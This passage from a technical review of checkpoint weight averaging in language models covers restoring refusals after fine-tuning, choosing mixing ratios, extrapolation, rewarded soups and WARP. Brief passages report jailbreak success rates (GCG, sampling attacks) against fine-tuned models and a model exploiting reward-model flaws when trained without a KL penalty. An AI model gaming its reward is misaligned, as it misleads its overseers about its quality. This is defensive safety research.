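In all of these cases, the earlier checkpoint was less safe, or at best more weakly trained. But fine-tuning a finished assistant for a narrow task can weaken its refusals, even if the training data is harmless. The earlier checkpoint is then the safer one, and lowering λ should restore safety.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use, then averaged the weights of each model from before and after fine-tuning. They tested safety with the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 330 in HEx-PHI, which cover 11 kinds of prohibited content, and used WildGuard, an open classifier, to judge whether each answer was harmful.

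For Llama 3 8B, the shares of harmful answers with linear averaging were:

| Task | AdvBench, fine-tuned | AdvBench, averaged | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.3% | 0.6% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 30.1% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Programming | 2.3% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The original assistant gave harmful answers to none of the AdvBench requests and 1.2% of the HEx-PHI ones, so averaging removed much of the damage but not all. The averaged Llama models scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned ones on all four new tasks, and across the three models, averaging improved 9 of the 12 task scores. Averaging also brought Llama's IFEval scores most of the way back to their original level.

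The benefit was smaller where fine-tuning had done less damage. On HEx-PHI, averaging reduced harmful answers in 10 of the 12 cases and slightly increased them in the other two. Some categories of harm did not improve.

After medical training, the SLERP average of Llama gave harmful answers to 24.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 4.1% for the linear average. The gap probably comes from different values of λ, since the two methods produce nearly the same weights at the same λ when the checkpoints are this close. Farn and colleagues chose λ for each method by its score on the new task, without considering safety. The SLERP model scored slightly higher on medical advice, but a developer who saw both results would be unlikely to choose it.

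Farn and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmless data, and used only direct harmful requests. The weights of a model deliberately trained to be harmful may have moved much further from those of its parent, and jailbreaks may still work on an averaged model that refuses direct requests.

Averaging can also limit the side effects of additional safety training, with the safer model as the later checkpoint. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes training that makes refusals more robust to small changes in a model's internal activity. To protect general ability, the method averages the resulting model with the original, using the largest λ that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five points of the original's. That λ was 0.5 for the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B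 but only 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, which therefore kept a tenth of the change from its safety training.

Other methods try to restore refusals without undoing the rest of the fine-tuning. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) subtracts a weight change associated with harmful behaviour and adjusts the model's activations during inference. On HEx-PHI, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 42.4% to 11.8%. Subtracting a task vector without adjusting the activations reduced it to 24.9%.

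Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, make an even narrower change. They run the aligned parent on harmful and harmless prompts and take the difference between its average internal activity on the two. This difference is called the "refusal direction", and earlier work found that it partly controls whether a model refuses. They then change the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen its activity along this direction, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests.

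In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2 7B, a simpler form of this edit reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak method, from 31% to 4%. The success rate of an attack that manipulates how the model samples its answers fell from 18.4% to 10.8% without the chat template, but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% with it. Unlike averaging, the edit requires a set of harmful prompts and access to the model's internal activity. But it can preserve most of what the model learned from its medical training, whereas averaging scales back every change by the same proportion.

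## Choosing the mixing ratio, for the whole model or layer by layer

Averaging reduces both wanted and unwanted changes, so no single mixing ratio is best for every purpose. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaks at λ = 0.5, while accuracy on MATH rises until λ = 0.9. Choosing a ratio therefore requires first deciding which losses are acceptable.

### A procedure for choosing one ratio

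1. Name the property to recover and choose a test for it, such as ECE on questions like the ones the model will face.
2. Set minimum scores for helpfulness and safety before looking at any results.
3. Make averages at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and test them all with the same prompts and sampling settings. The merging program should also produce the two end models, because a difference between its λ = 1 model and the released one reveals a fault in the setup.
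4. Discard every ratio that misses a minimum, take the best of the rest, and try a few more ratios near the limit.
5. Confirm the choice on tests that played no part in it.

The results of Hu and colleagues for Gemma 3 27B with SLERP can serve as an example:

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 49.4 | 0.037 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.4 | 0.156 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
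| 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.219 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.6 | 51.1 | 0.254 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| 0.7 | 51.0 | 0.284 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
| 0.8 | 50.6 | 0.312 | 75.6 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 49.8 | 0.341 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 47.8 | 0.478 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

Suppose a developer wants more accurate and better calibrated answers to exam-style questions. The model with λ = 0.5 has the highest accuracy, but it follows all the instructions in only about half of the IFEval prompts, which is too few for an assistant. If the developer requires an IFEval score of at least 75%, only λ = 0.8, 0.9 and 1 qualify, and 0.8 has the best accuracy and ECE of the three. Compared with the post-trained model, it gains 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro and lowers the ECE from 0.478 to 0.312, but loses 5 points on IFEval and 1 on MATH.

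A finer search would not help much here, because a straight line between the IFEval scores at λ = 0.7 and 0.8 reaches 75% at about λ = 0.795. If the minimum were 70%, the same line would suggest trying 0.75.

The choice of 0.8 still needs confirmation, because the model succeeded on 409 of the 541 prompts (75.6%), only three more than the 75% minimum requires. With a standard error of 1.8 points, there is roughly a one in three chance that its true success rate is below 75%. The linear average at λ = 0.8, whose weights are almost the same, scored 77.6%. A developer who can't accept the risk of falling below 75% could require 77% in the sweep, which would move the choice to λ = 0.9, with an ECE of 0.341.

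Most of the improvement in ECE also comes from the last tenth of the path, where a mismatch in prompt formats may have inflated it. The λ = 1 check in step 3 would show whether the improvement is real. The example has no safety minimum because Hu and colleagues published no safety scores for this model. Choosing a ratio for actual use would require counting refusals at that ratio.

ECE rises with λ throughout, so a developer who cares only about calibration should choose the lowest λ that meets the minimums. MMLU-Pro accuracy instead peaks at some λ, and going below that λ reduces helpfulness without improving accuracy.

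### Why published ratios differ

| Source | Checkpoints | Aim | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Base and post-trained | Accuracy and calibration | 0.5 as a default |
| İrsoy and colleagues | Base and post-trained | Few-shot score alone | Often 0.5 to 0.6 |
| İrsoy and colleagues | Base and post-trained, three 70B models | Few-shot score, with at most a 1% relative loss in win rate | 0.625 to 0.75 |
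| Lin and colleagues | SFT and after RLHF | Less alignment tax at the same reward | 0.2 as printed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base and post-trained | Varied answers that stay valid | 0.15, 0.50 and 0.10 as printed |

Much of the disagreement comes from the minimums. The two rows for İrsoy and colleagues use the same kind of checkpoints and the same few-shot tests, but limiting the loss in win rate moves the choice towards the post-trained model. The default of 0.5 has no such limit.

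That default also has narrower support than it seems. Hu and colleagues say the best ratio settles at around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Their MMLU-Pro results for Gemma 3 fit this claim, with peaks at 0.4 for the model with 12 billion parameters and 0.5 for the one with 27 billion. On GPQA, the same two models peak at 0.2 and 0.7, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The Qwen2.5 models peak on MMLU-Pro at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, in order of size.

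If the merged model must still work as an assistant, sweeping λ from about 0.6 to 1 is a better starting point than any single default. Sometimes no average will perform well enough. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval scores are already much lower at λ = 0.9 than at λ = 1. Unless those drops come from a faulty test setup, a developer who requires a strict minimum score should keep the post-trained model and correct its confidence with temperature scaling.

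### Which model gets the 0.2?

Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting the reward. Their formula defines the ratio as the RLHF model's share, and their appendix likewise describes a path from the SFT model to the RLHF model. Read literally, the advice is to keep only a fifth of the change from RLHF. That would not hurt the reward only if the other four fifths had contributed almost nothing to it.

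Other evidence makes this unlikely. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model to score averages of SFT models and their DPO or RLHF versions, and the averages usually scored between the two. Their DPO training also raised a Zephyr model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 4.7% to 14.7%. An average with λ = 0.2 should therefore lose much of the gain. But when Lin and colleagues applied their ratio of 0.2 to a released Zephyr model, its win rate rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

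The two models differ, and the average in the second test used different ratios for different layers, but the results still fit better if 0.2 is the share of the SFT model, which would make λ = 0.8. That reading would also explain why the averaged Zephyr regained only about a point on reading comprehension and translation. The paper's text is ambiguous, but anyone with the two checkpoints can resolve this by measuring the reward at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8.

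### Ratios above 1

A ratio above 1 moves a model further from its base, so it won't help recover calibration or diversity, but it might make the model more helpful.

The full results of Hu and colleagues for Gemma 3 12B, extrapolating from the base model, show how the collapse develops:

| λ | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 | 0.533 |
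| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 0.548 |
| 1.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 36.7 | 0.565 |
| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 29.5 | 0.608 |
| 1.7 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 22.2 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0.672 |

At λ = 1.1, the losses on IFEval and MATH are small enough to be due to chance. By λ = 2, accuracy on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions is close to that of random guessing, but the model's average confidence is still near 79%.

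Zheng and colleagues had much better results with a method they call ExPO. They extrapolated from an SFT checkpoint through its DPO or RLHF version:

θ = θ_post + α(θ_post − θ_SFT), so λ = 1 + α

For each of 12 open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, they tried λ from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the value whose outputs a separate reward model scored highest on a development set. All 12 improved on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, where length-controlled win rates rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points. Average scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning generally rose slightly.

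The argument for the method is that a small step in the direction of training should keep improving a model if training stopped before reaching the best point in that direction. If Ω measures how well the model satisfies human preferences and Δ is the change in weights from SFT to the final model, then for small α:

Ω(θ_post + αΔ) ≈ Ω(θ_post) + α ∇Ω(θ_post) · Δ

The step helps as long as the last term is positive. This fits the earlier result that a geometric mix at ratio λ corresponds to RLHF with penalty β/λ. A ratio of 1.5 is like reducing the penalty by a third, which should help if the original penalty was too strong or training ended early.

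Zheng and colleagues tested this by training Zephyr with DPO on different shares of the same preference data. The SFT model's length-controlled win rate was 8.7%.

| Preference data used | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The model extrapolated from training on 20% of the data beat the one trained on all of it. But the gain was much smaller with 40% of the data than with 20%, so undertraining does not fully explain it. The direction of the weight change also matters, and it can include unwanted changes. For the model trained on 20% of the data, the ordinary win rate rose by 14.2 points but the length-controlled one rose by only 8.4, which suggests that part of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

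The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Extrapolating from SFT to DPO exaggerates a smaller and more uniform change than extrapolating across all of post-training, and Zheng and colleagues stopped at 1.5 and chose the ratio separately for each model. They also mostly measured a judge model's preferences, whereas Gemma's worst collapses were on mathematics and checkable instructions. A developer with an SFT checkpoint and a lightly trained DPO model could reasonably try ratios from 1.1 to 1.5, testing accuracy, answer length and refusals as well as the win rate. A developer with only a base model and a finished assistant has little reason to go above 1.

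### Averaging an instruct model with a reasoning model

Some developers release two post-trained versions of one model. The instruct version answers directly, and the reasoning version first writes a long chain of thought, which makes it more accurate on hard problems but slower and more expensive. Averaging their weights could give a model that reasons at moderate length. In this section, λ is the reasoning model's share in the average.

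Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, tested this with two pairs of Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They had reason to expect trouble because the models in each pair were far apart. The distance was 7.9% of the length of the instruct model's weight vector for the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% for the larger pair, compared with only about 0.6% for two pairs that others had merged successfully. The difference between the models was also spread densely over the weights. When they dropped half of it at random and rescaled the rest, as DARE does, the models almost entirely lost the ability to produce language.

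Plain averaging still worked, and no model along the path collapsed with either linear interpolation or SLERP. As λ rose, the models generally wrote more tokens and solved more competition mathematics problems. Scores on science questions stayed fairly steady, but creative writing got worse at some ratios. Some averaged models were more accurate than the reasoning model and used fewer tokens.

In certain ranges of λ, a small change made a large difference to the model's behaviour, which Lan and colleagues call a "phase change". They suggest that the averaged models resemble checkpoints from a training run that gradually turns a direct model into a reasoning one. Comparing them with real checkpoints from such a run would test this idea.

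*OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, adopts the view that behaviour passes through three distinct stages as the mixing ratio changes. Its average of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct and reasoning models scored 20.0%, slightly below the reasoning model but well above the instruct model's 13.5%. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) averaged a model that had learned to reason from multiple-choice questions with one that had learned from free-form questions. Most features of their reasoning changed smoothly with the ratio, but on MATH-500 nearly all of them shifted sharply.

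*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) offers a proof that averages of an instruct and a reasoning model stay usable. It states that for every λ between 0 and 1,

L(θ(λ)) ≤ max{L(θ_instruct), L(θ_reasoning)} + ε

where L is the loss and ε a small number. The proof argues that both models descend from one base model and must therefore be linearly mode connected. Shared ancestry isn't enough for that, as Frankle and colleagues showed with image classifiers that split too early in training. Even if the bound holds, it limits only how bad the loss can get, so a model could still switch abruptly from short answers to long ones.

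The tests on real models are better evidence that this kind of average works, though the Qwen3 results cover only one model family. They also show that a grid with steps of 0.1 can miss an abrupt change. If a score jumps between two neighbouring ratios, the developer should test several ratios in between. The developer should always test the exact ratio they plan to use.

### Heterogeneous model averaging

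Different layers of a network have different functions, so a single ratio for all of them may not be the best way to combine the two checkpoints. Lin and colleagues found a benefit from averaging only the early layers, so they developed heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each block of layers its own ratio.

HMA divides the network into K blocks, three by default. In OpenLLaMA-3B, these are layers 1 to 8, 9 to 17 and 18 to 26. Block k of the averaged model is

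θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = (1 − λ_k) θ_SFT⁽ᵏ⁾ + λ_k θ_RLHF⁽ᵏ⁾

and the method looks for the ratios that solve

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to (1/K) Σ_k λ_k = λ and 0 ≤ λ_k ≤ 1

The developer still chooses the mean ratio λ, so moving one block towards the RLHF model means moving another back. At a mean of 0.8, for example, the blocks could have ratios of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Without this constraint, maximising reward would tend to push every block to the RLHF model and bring back the whole alignment tax. Fixing the mean controls forgetting only roughly, because RLHF may have changed some blocks much more than others.

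Maximising the reward directly would require another round of reinforcement learning, so Lin and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They have the RLHF model answer prompts from its training data and take about 2,000 of the 5,000 highest-reward answers. They then adjust the mixing ratios to make those answers as probable as possible, keeping both models' weights fixed. The method needs no data from the tasks it is meant to protect, which is useful when a developer wants to keep a wide range of abilities.

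The published formula for enforcing the constraint seems to contain an error. It turns a free number s_k for each block into a ratio:

λ_k = λ · (σ(s_k) + ε) / Σ_i (σ(s_i) + ε)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ε limits how unequal the ratios can become. Ratios from this formula add up to λ, so with three blocks their mean is λ/3. Multiplying by K corrects the mean, but individual ratios can then exceed 1 if λ is large and ε is small, so a program should check for that. The paper's example of the allowed range matches the uncorrected formula. If the original code has the same error, the reported mean ratios are wrong, but the trade-off curves between reward and test scores are still valid because each point comes from a model that was tested.

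On those curves, HMA did better than uniform averaging after rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Six or nine blocks gave slightly worse trade-offs than three, but still better ones than a uniform ratio. At the same mean ratio, more blocks raised the reward and lowered reading comprehension, which suggests that having more ratios to adjust let them overfit to the reward.

Fitting the ratios to the abilities themselves has a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues used an earlier method, AdaMerging, to fit 26 layer ratios on reading comprehension, and the merged model preserved common-sense question answering poorly.

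Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to a second model, whose win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. Both this result and the Zephyr result above compare HMA with the unaveraged model, so neither shows how much the separate ratios contributed. Zephyr's gain is also smaller than the difference between two published scores for the unaveraged model, which Lin and colleagues measured at 8.1% and Zheng and colleagues at 10.2%.

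*GRIP* (2026) goes further for pairs of instruct and reasoning models. It gives every module its own ratio and learns the ratios from a reward, again without changing either model's weights. With so many ratios, a developer would need to check abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

### Selective layer restoration

Layer-by-layer mixing can also be all or nothing. Zhang and colleagues reset one continuous run of layers to the base model's weights and keep the post-trained weights in the others. In effect, λ is 0 inside the run and 1 outside it. They call this selective layer restoration (SLR), and it is meant to bring back varied outputs.

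Choosing the layers is difficult. A model with 32 layers has over four billion possible subsets of layers, but only about 500 of these are runs of consecutive layers. Testing even 500 models on story writing would be slow, and judging the stories would be subjective. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a simple substitute task in which the model must output only a random digit or letter from a given range, such as an integer from 0 to 5.

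One look at the model's probabilities for its first token gives both scores for a prompt with valid answers V:

Q = Σ_{v ∈ V} p(v) and D = −Σ_{v ∈ V} p̃(v) log p̃(v), where p̃(v) = p(v)/Q

Q is the probability of a valid answer, and D is the entropy of the valid answers. If a model puts 90% of its valid probability on one digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other five, D is 0.49, compared with 1.79 when all six digits are equally likely. The method averages both scores over 40 prompts and picks the run of layers with the highest D among those that keep Q at or above 90% of the post-trained model's value. Searching every run takes 30 minutes to an hour on one A100 GPU.

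Counting from layer 0, the search chose layers 12 to 17 for Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and 17 to 27 for Gemma 2 9B. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with uniform averages whose ratios they had chosen using the same task. One test asked 40 questions with many right answers, such as the name of a US national park, 128 times each. Coverage is the share of the right answers that a model gave at least once. Another test used 100 school mathematics problems for each model family. All figures are in %:

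| Model | Version | Valid answers | Coverage | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Post-trained | 98.6 | 20.4 | 4.5 | 66.3 |
| Llama | Uniform average | 98.1 | 28.5 | 13.6 | 80.0 |
| Llama | SLR | 96.8 | 46.1 | 15.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen | Post-trained | 99.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen | Uniform average | 97.7 | 12.4 | 28.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen | SLR | 97.8 | 22.6 | 32.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma | Post-trained | 99.4 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 26.3 |
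| Gemma | Uniform average | 99.3 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 44.2 |
| Gemma | SLR | 97.8 | 30.7 | 21.2 | 84.2 |

SLR more than doubled coverage in all three models and lowered validity by about 2 points. Raising the post-trained models' sampling temperature to 1.5 increased their coverage only to 32.9%, 12.3% and 16.7%, well below SLR's coverage at the normal temperature. On jokes, poems and stories, Zhang and colleagues report that SLR increased diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered quality by 2.1%, while the uniform averages lowered quality by 6.0%.

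The mathematics results exaggerate the benefit because Zhang and colleagues used only problems that the post-trained model had failed when always choosing its most probable token. Almost any model that behaves differently will look better on those problems, and the more it differs, the more it may gain. The results show that SLR finds solutions the post-trained model misses, but they don't measure how much accuracy it loses on the problems that model already solved.

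The comparison with uniform averaging depends on the mixing ratios, and it is unclear whether the paper reports the base model's shares or the post-trained model's. The Gemma average gave valid answers 99.3% of the time and had barely more coverage than the post-trained model, which would be odd if it were 90% base. Hu and colleagues found that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 average with that much base model followed instructions hardly better than the base model itself. This is further evidence that λ was really 0.85 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma.

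If so, the Llama and Gemma averages were mild, and a lower λ might have raised their coverage while reducing their validity somewhat. A full sweep of uniform ratios would make a fairer comparison. The result for Qwen is more convincing, because SLR had nearly twice the coverage of the uniform average at the same validity.

To check that the choice of layers matters, Zhang and colleagues also reset the same number of layers at the start or end of each network. Resetting the first layers barely changed coverage. For Llama, resetting the last six raised coverage to only 27.4% and reduced valid answers to 90.1%. The Qwen results, however, are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its chosen run, 12 to 27, is already the last 16. The two versions should be the same model, yet the paper reports 97.8% valid answers for one and 69.5% for the other. Either the run or the comparison must be misprinted,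 so anyone using SLR on Qwen should repeat the search.

With HMA, Lin and colleagues found that averaging early layers helped most to keep language skills, whereas resetting early layers with SLR did nothing for diversity. The right layers therefore seem to depend on the property a developer wants back. Zhang and colleagues did not measure SLR's effect on calibration or refusals, and resetting a layer removes all the safety training it received. An SLR model needs the same minimum scores and final tests as a uniform average. The uniform average is simpler to make and worth trying first.

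## Averaging models trained for different rewards, and averaging during RLHF

In most of the averages so far, one checkpoint was an earlier stage of the other, and λ set how much of the later training to keep. A developer can also train several copies of the same SFT model for different aims and average them in the same way. This average trades one aim against another, such as completeness against factual accuracy in summaries.

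### Rewarded soups

Ordinary RLHF maximises a single reward. A developer who wants summaries to be both complete and accurate must decide before training how much each quality counts, and every user gets the result of that decision. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, put off the decision until training is over. Their method has three steps:

1. Start from one SFT model.
2. Make a copy for each reward, and train each copy with reinforcement learning on that reward alone.
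3. Average the copies with various shares, score the averages on validation examples, and keep the one that suits the user best.

With N copies, the average is

θ = λ_1θ_1 + λ_2θ_2 + … + λ_Nθ_N

where each share λ_i is at least 0 and the shares add up to 1. The standard alternative mixes the rewards instead of the weights. For each trade-off, the developer trains a separate model on (1 − μ)R_1 + μR_2, where μ is the share of the second reward.

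The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first extends linear mode connectivity to rewards. For every reward R_k, the average should score at least as well as the same average of the copies' scores:

R_k(Σ_i λ_iθ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i R_k(θ_i)

Suppose one copy scores 10 for completeness and 2 for accuracy, and the other scores 4 and 8. Their equal average should score at least 7 for completeness and 5 for accuracy. That could still be a poor result if training on mixed rewards gave a model with scores of 9 and 7. The second hypothesis is that the averages cover the whole Pareto front that the same training procedure could reach, which would rule this out.

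The second hypothesis implies a lemma that if a user's own reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, some average of the copies maximises it. This is because the averages cover the Pareto front, which always contains a model that maximises such a sum. The lemma doesn't determine each copy's share of the average, and it doesn't apply to a user who cares about something that none of the rewards measures.

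Rame and colleagues proved that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights with compatible curvature. A small example shows why the result is only approximate. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and these rewards:

R_1 = −(4x² + y²) and R_2 = −((x − 1)² + 4(y − 1)²)

The best copy for R_1 is at (0, 0) and the best for R_2 is at (1, 1), and each scores −5 on the other's reward. Their midpoint scores −1.25 on both rewards, much better than the −2.5 that the first hypothesis requires. But training on the mixed reward could reach a model at (0.2, 0.8), which would score −0.8 on both and which no average of the two copies can reach.

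### How soups compare with training on mixed rewards

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions and then trained with PPO. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another factual accuracy. On both news articles and Reddit posts, the scores of the averaged models lay above the straight line between those of the two specialised copies, as the first hypothesis predicts. The curve of averages also passed through the score of the model trained on an equal mix of the rewards.

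Rame and colleagues compared whole fronts by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for the soup and 0.340 for mixed rewards, making the soup about 8% worse. On Reddit posts, the areas were 1.176 and 1.186, making the soup about 1% better. They trained with LoRA, which may keep the copies closer together than full fine-tuning would, so these results may not carry over to copies that have drifted further apart.

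In image captioning, the two rewards were BLEU1, which is higher when more of a caption's words appear in human captions, and ROUGE, which is higher when a caption covers more of the human wording. The two fronts had the same area, 0.140. Setting each copy's share of the average equal to the user's preference for its reward was close to optimal, so a developer who knows the preference may not need to search for the best shares. An equal average of five copies, each trained on a different caption metric, beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which that model had already been trained to optimise.

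An averaged model can score higher than a specialised copy on the reward that copy was trained for. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an image generator with 2.2 billion weights, one for each of two models of human taste, *ava* and *cafe*. Averaging the copies with a share of 0.1 or 0.2 for the *cafe* copy gave a higher *ava* score than the *ava* copy achieved alone.

Their results for locating objects in pictures are less encouraging. Training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal average of the copies trained for small, medium and large objects only matched the starting model. Training on the mixed reward did no better, so the conflict between the aims may be the problem.

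### What a soup costs

Suppose a developer wants to offer eleven trade-offs between two rewards, from all of one to all of the other in steps of a tenth. Training a model on each mix of rewards takes eleven runs, while a soup takes only two, one for each reward. The developer makes the nine models in between by averaging those two models' weights, then tests each one. With four rewards and the same steps, a soup can produce all 286 combinations from four training runs.

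A soup saves training runs only when a developer wants several trade-offs between rewards. A developer who already knows the right mix of two rewards can train on it in one run, while a soup needs two. Testing also takes a lot of compute as the number of copies grows, because every candidate average has to be run on the validation prompts.

### Why a soup does not bring back the base model

Every copy in a soup has already been through SFT and reinforcement learning. If δ_i is the change that reinforcement learning made to copy i, an average of two copies is

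θ = θ_SFT + λ_1δ_1 + λ_2δ_2, with λ_1 + λ_2 = 1

The average keeps the whole change made by SFT, whatever share each copy gets. If both copies are overconfident or tell nearly the same story every time, neither has the lost calibration or variety to contribute. The average might be less confident on questions where the copies disagree, but it would probably stay overconfident where they make the same mistake.

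The average usually moves some way back towards the SFT model. If δ_1 and δ_2 have the same length and are at right angles, their equal average is about 71% as long as either one. A developer who wants to move further back can include the SFT or base model in the average, for example with shares of 0.4 for each copy and 0.2 for the base model. Such a mixture would need the same safety and calibration tests as any other average with the base model.

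### WARP

Alexandre Ramé, who led the work on soups, later used averaging to improve RLHF with a single reward. In *WARP* ("weight averaged rewarded policies"), Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) sought more reward for a given amount of forgetting. They measured forgetting by the KL divergence from the SFT model, which is the average of log(π/π_SFT) over the trained model's answers. The RLHF objective penalizes this divergence with weight β.

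WARP averages weights in three ways. The first concerns the penalty. Ordinary RLHF penalizes distance from the fixed SFT model, while WARP penalizes distance from a moving average of the model in training:

θ_avg ← (1 − m)θ_avg + mθ, with m = 0.01

Each training step updates the moving average to 99% of its previous value plus 1% of the current model's weights. A set of weights loses half its influence in about 69 steps. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the model changes more than how far it can eventually move.

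In the second stage, WARP merges separate training runs that start from the same weights and differ only in the order of the prompts. It applies spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) to the changes each run made to those weights, δ_1 and δ_2, instead of to the full weights. The full weights point in almost the same direction, but the changes were nearly at right angles to each other, so SLERP keeps their length while a linear average shortens it.

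The third stage moves the merged model part of the way back to its starting weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_start + λθ_merged

This is the same interpolation that Lin and colleagues used to reduce the alignment tax. WARP can then repeat all three stages from the model at λ = 0.3. A single round gives a curve of models to choose from, and later rounds are meant to improve that curve.

### What WARP gained

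Ramé and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemma 7B. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 when the KL penalty weight β was 0.1 and reached about −0.46 when β was 0.01. Without a penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, a sign that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model. The moving anchor reached higher rewards than the fixed ones and gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

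Merging two runs with SLERP produced a higher reward than either run, with slightly more KL divergence. Linear averaging raised the reward less but lowered the KL divergence. Interpolating the merged model back towards the initial weights then gave better trade-offs than stopping either training run early. Most of this benefit came from the reward falling more slowly than the KL divergence, which fell almost in proportion to the interpolation coefficient λ.

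Interpolating a single run back to its start gained much less than merging separate runs, and averaging four checkpoints from that run before interpolating did not help. Merging more runs, up to the five tested, improved the curve further.

To check the results without relying on the reward model, Ramé and colleagues compared answers side by side with those of other models. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better. Worse answers got negative scores.

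| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Released version 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round of WARP produces most of the improvement, and rounds after the third add none. Three rounds with two runs each take 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 in the standard run. A fairer test would give the single-run method the same amount of compute.

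The third-round model also beat the released version 1.1 on six standard tests. It scored 66.8% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for version 1.1, 31.0% on MATH, compared with 25.6%, and 57.6% on MMLU, compared with 56.4%. Google trained version 1.1 separately, so these gains can't be credited to weight averaging alone.

Answers grew longer as KL divergence rose, and repeated rounds also lengthened them, with the third round producing longer answers than the first at the same KL divergence. Ramé and colleagues merged a run trained with a small length penalty with one trained without it, in effect making a rewarded soup inside WARP. The merged model wrote shorter answers and had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

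They also found that two answers from the same model became more similar as its KL divergence from the SFT model rose. Moving the weights back towards the SFT model should therefore restore some diversity, but only what the model lost after SFT. As the Olmo 3 results showed, SFT can cause most of the loss. Ramé and colleagues did not move the weights towards the base model or measure calibration.

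Some released models, such as Llama 3.3, were already produced using checkpoint averaging. When a developer interpolates between such a model and its base, a ratio that worked for a model from a single training run may be too low.

### Merging at every training step

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) merge at every training step, whereas WARP merges after thousands of steps. They expected that averaging once after training would only trade reward for retained ability, but that repeated merging could steer training towards a model with more of both.

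Call the optimizer's next update Δθ and the SFT model's share α. Leaving out the step that drops some of the changes, a direct version of the idea would be

θ_new = θ + (1 − α)Δθ + α(θ_SFT − θ)

This makes the normal update and then pulls the model slightly back towards the SFT model. Lu and colleagues found that the direct approach was unstable and needed extra memory, so they used a simpler rule:

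θ_new = θ + (1 − α)Δθ + α(θ_SFT − θ_base)

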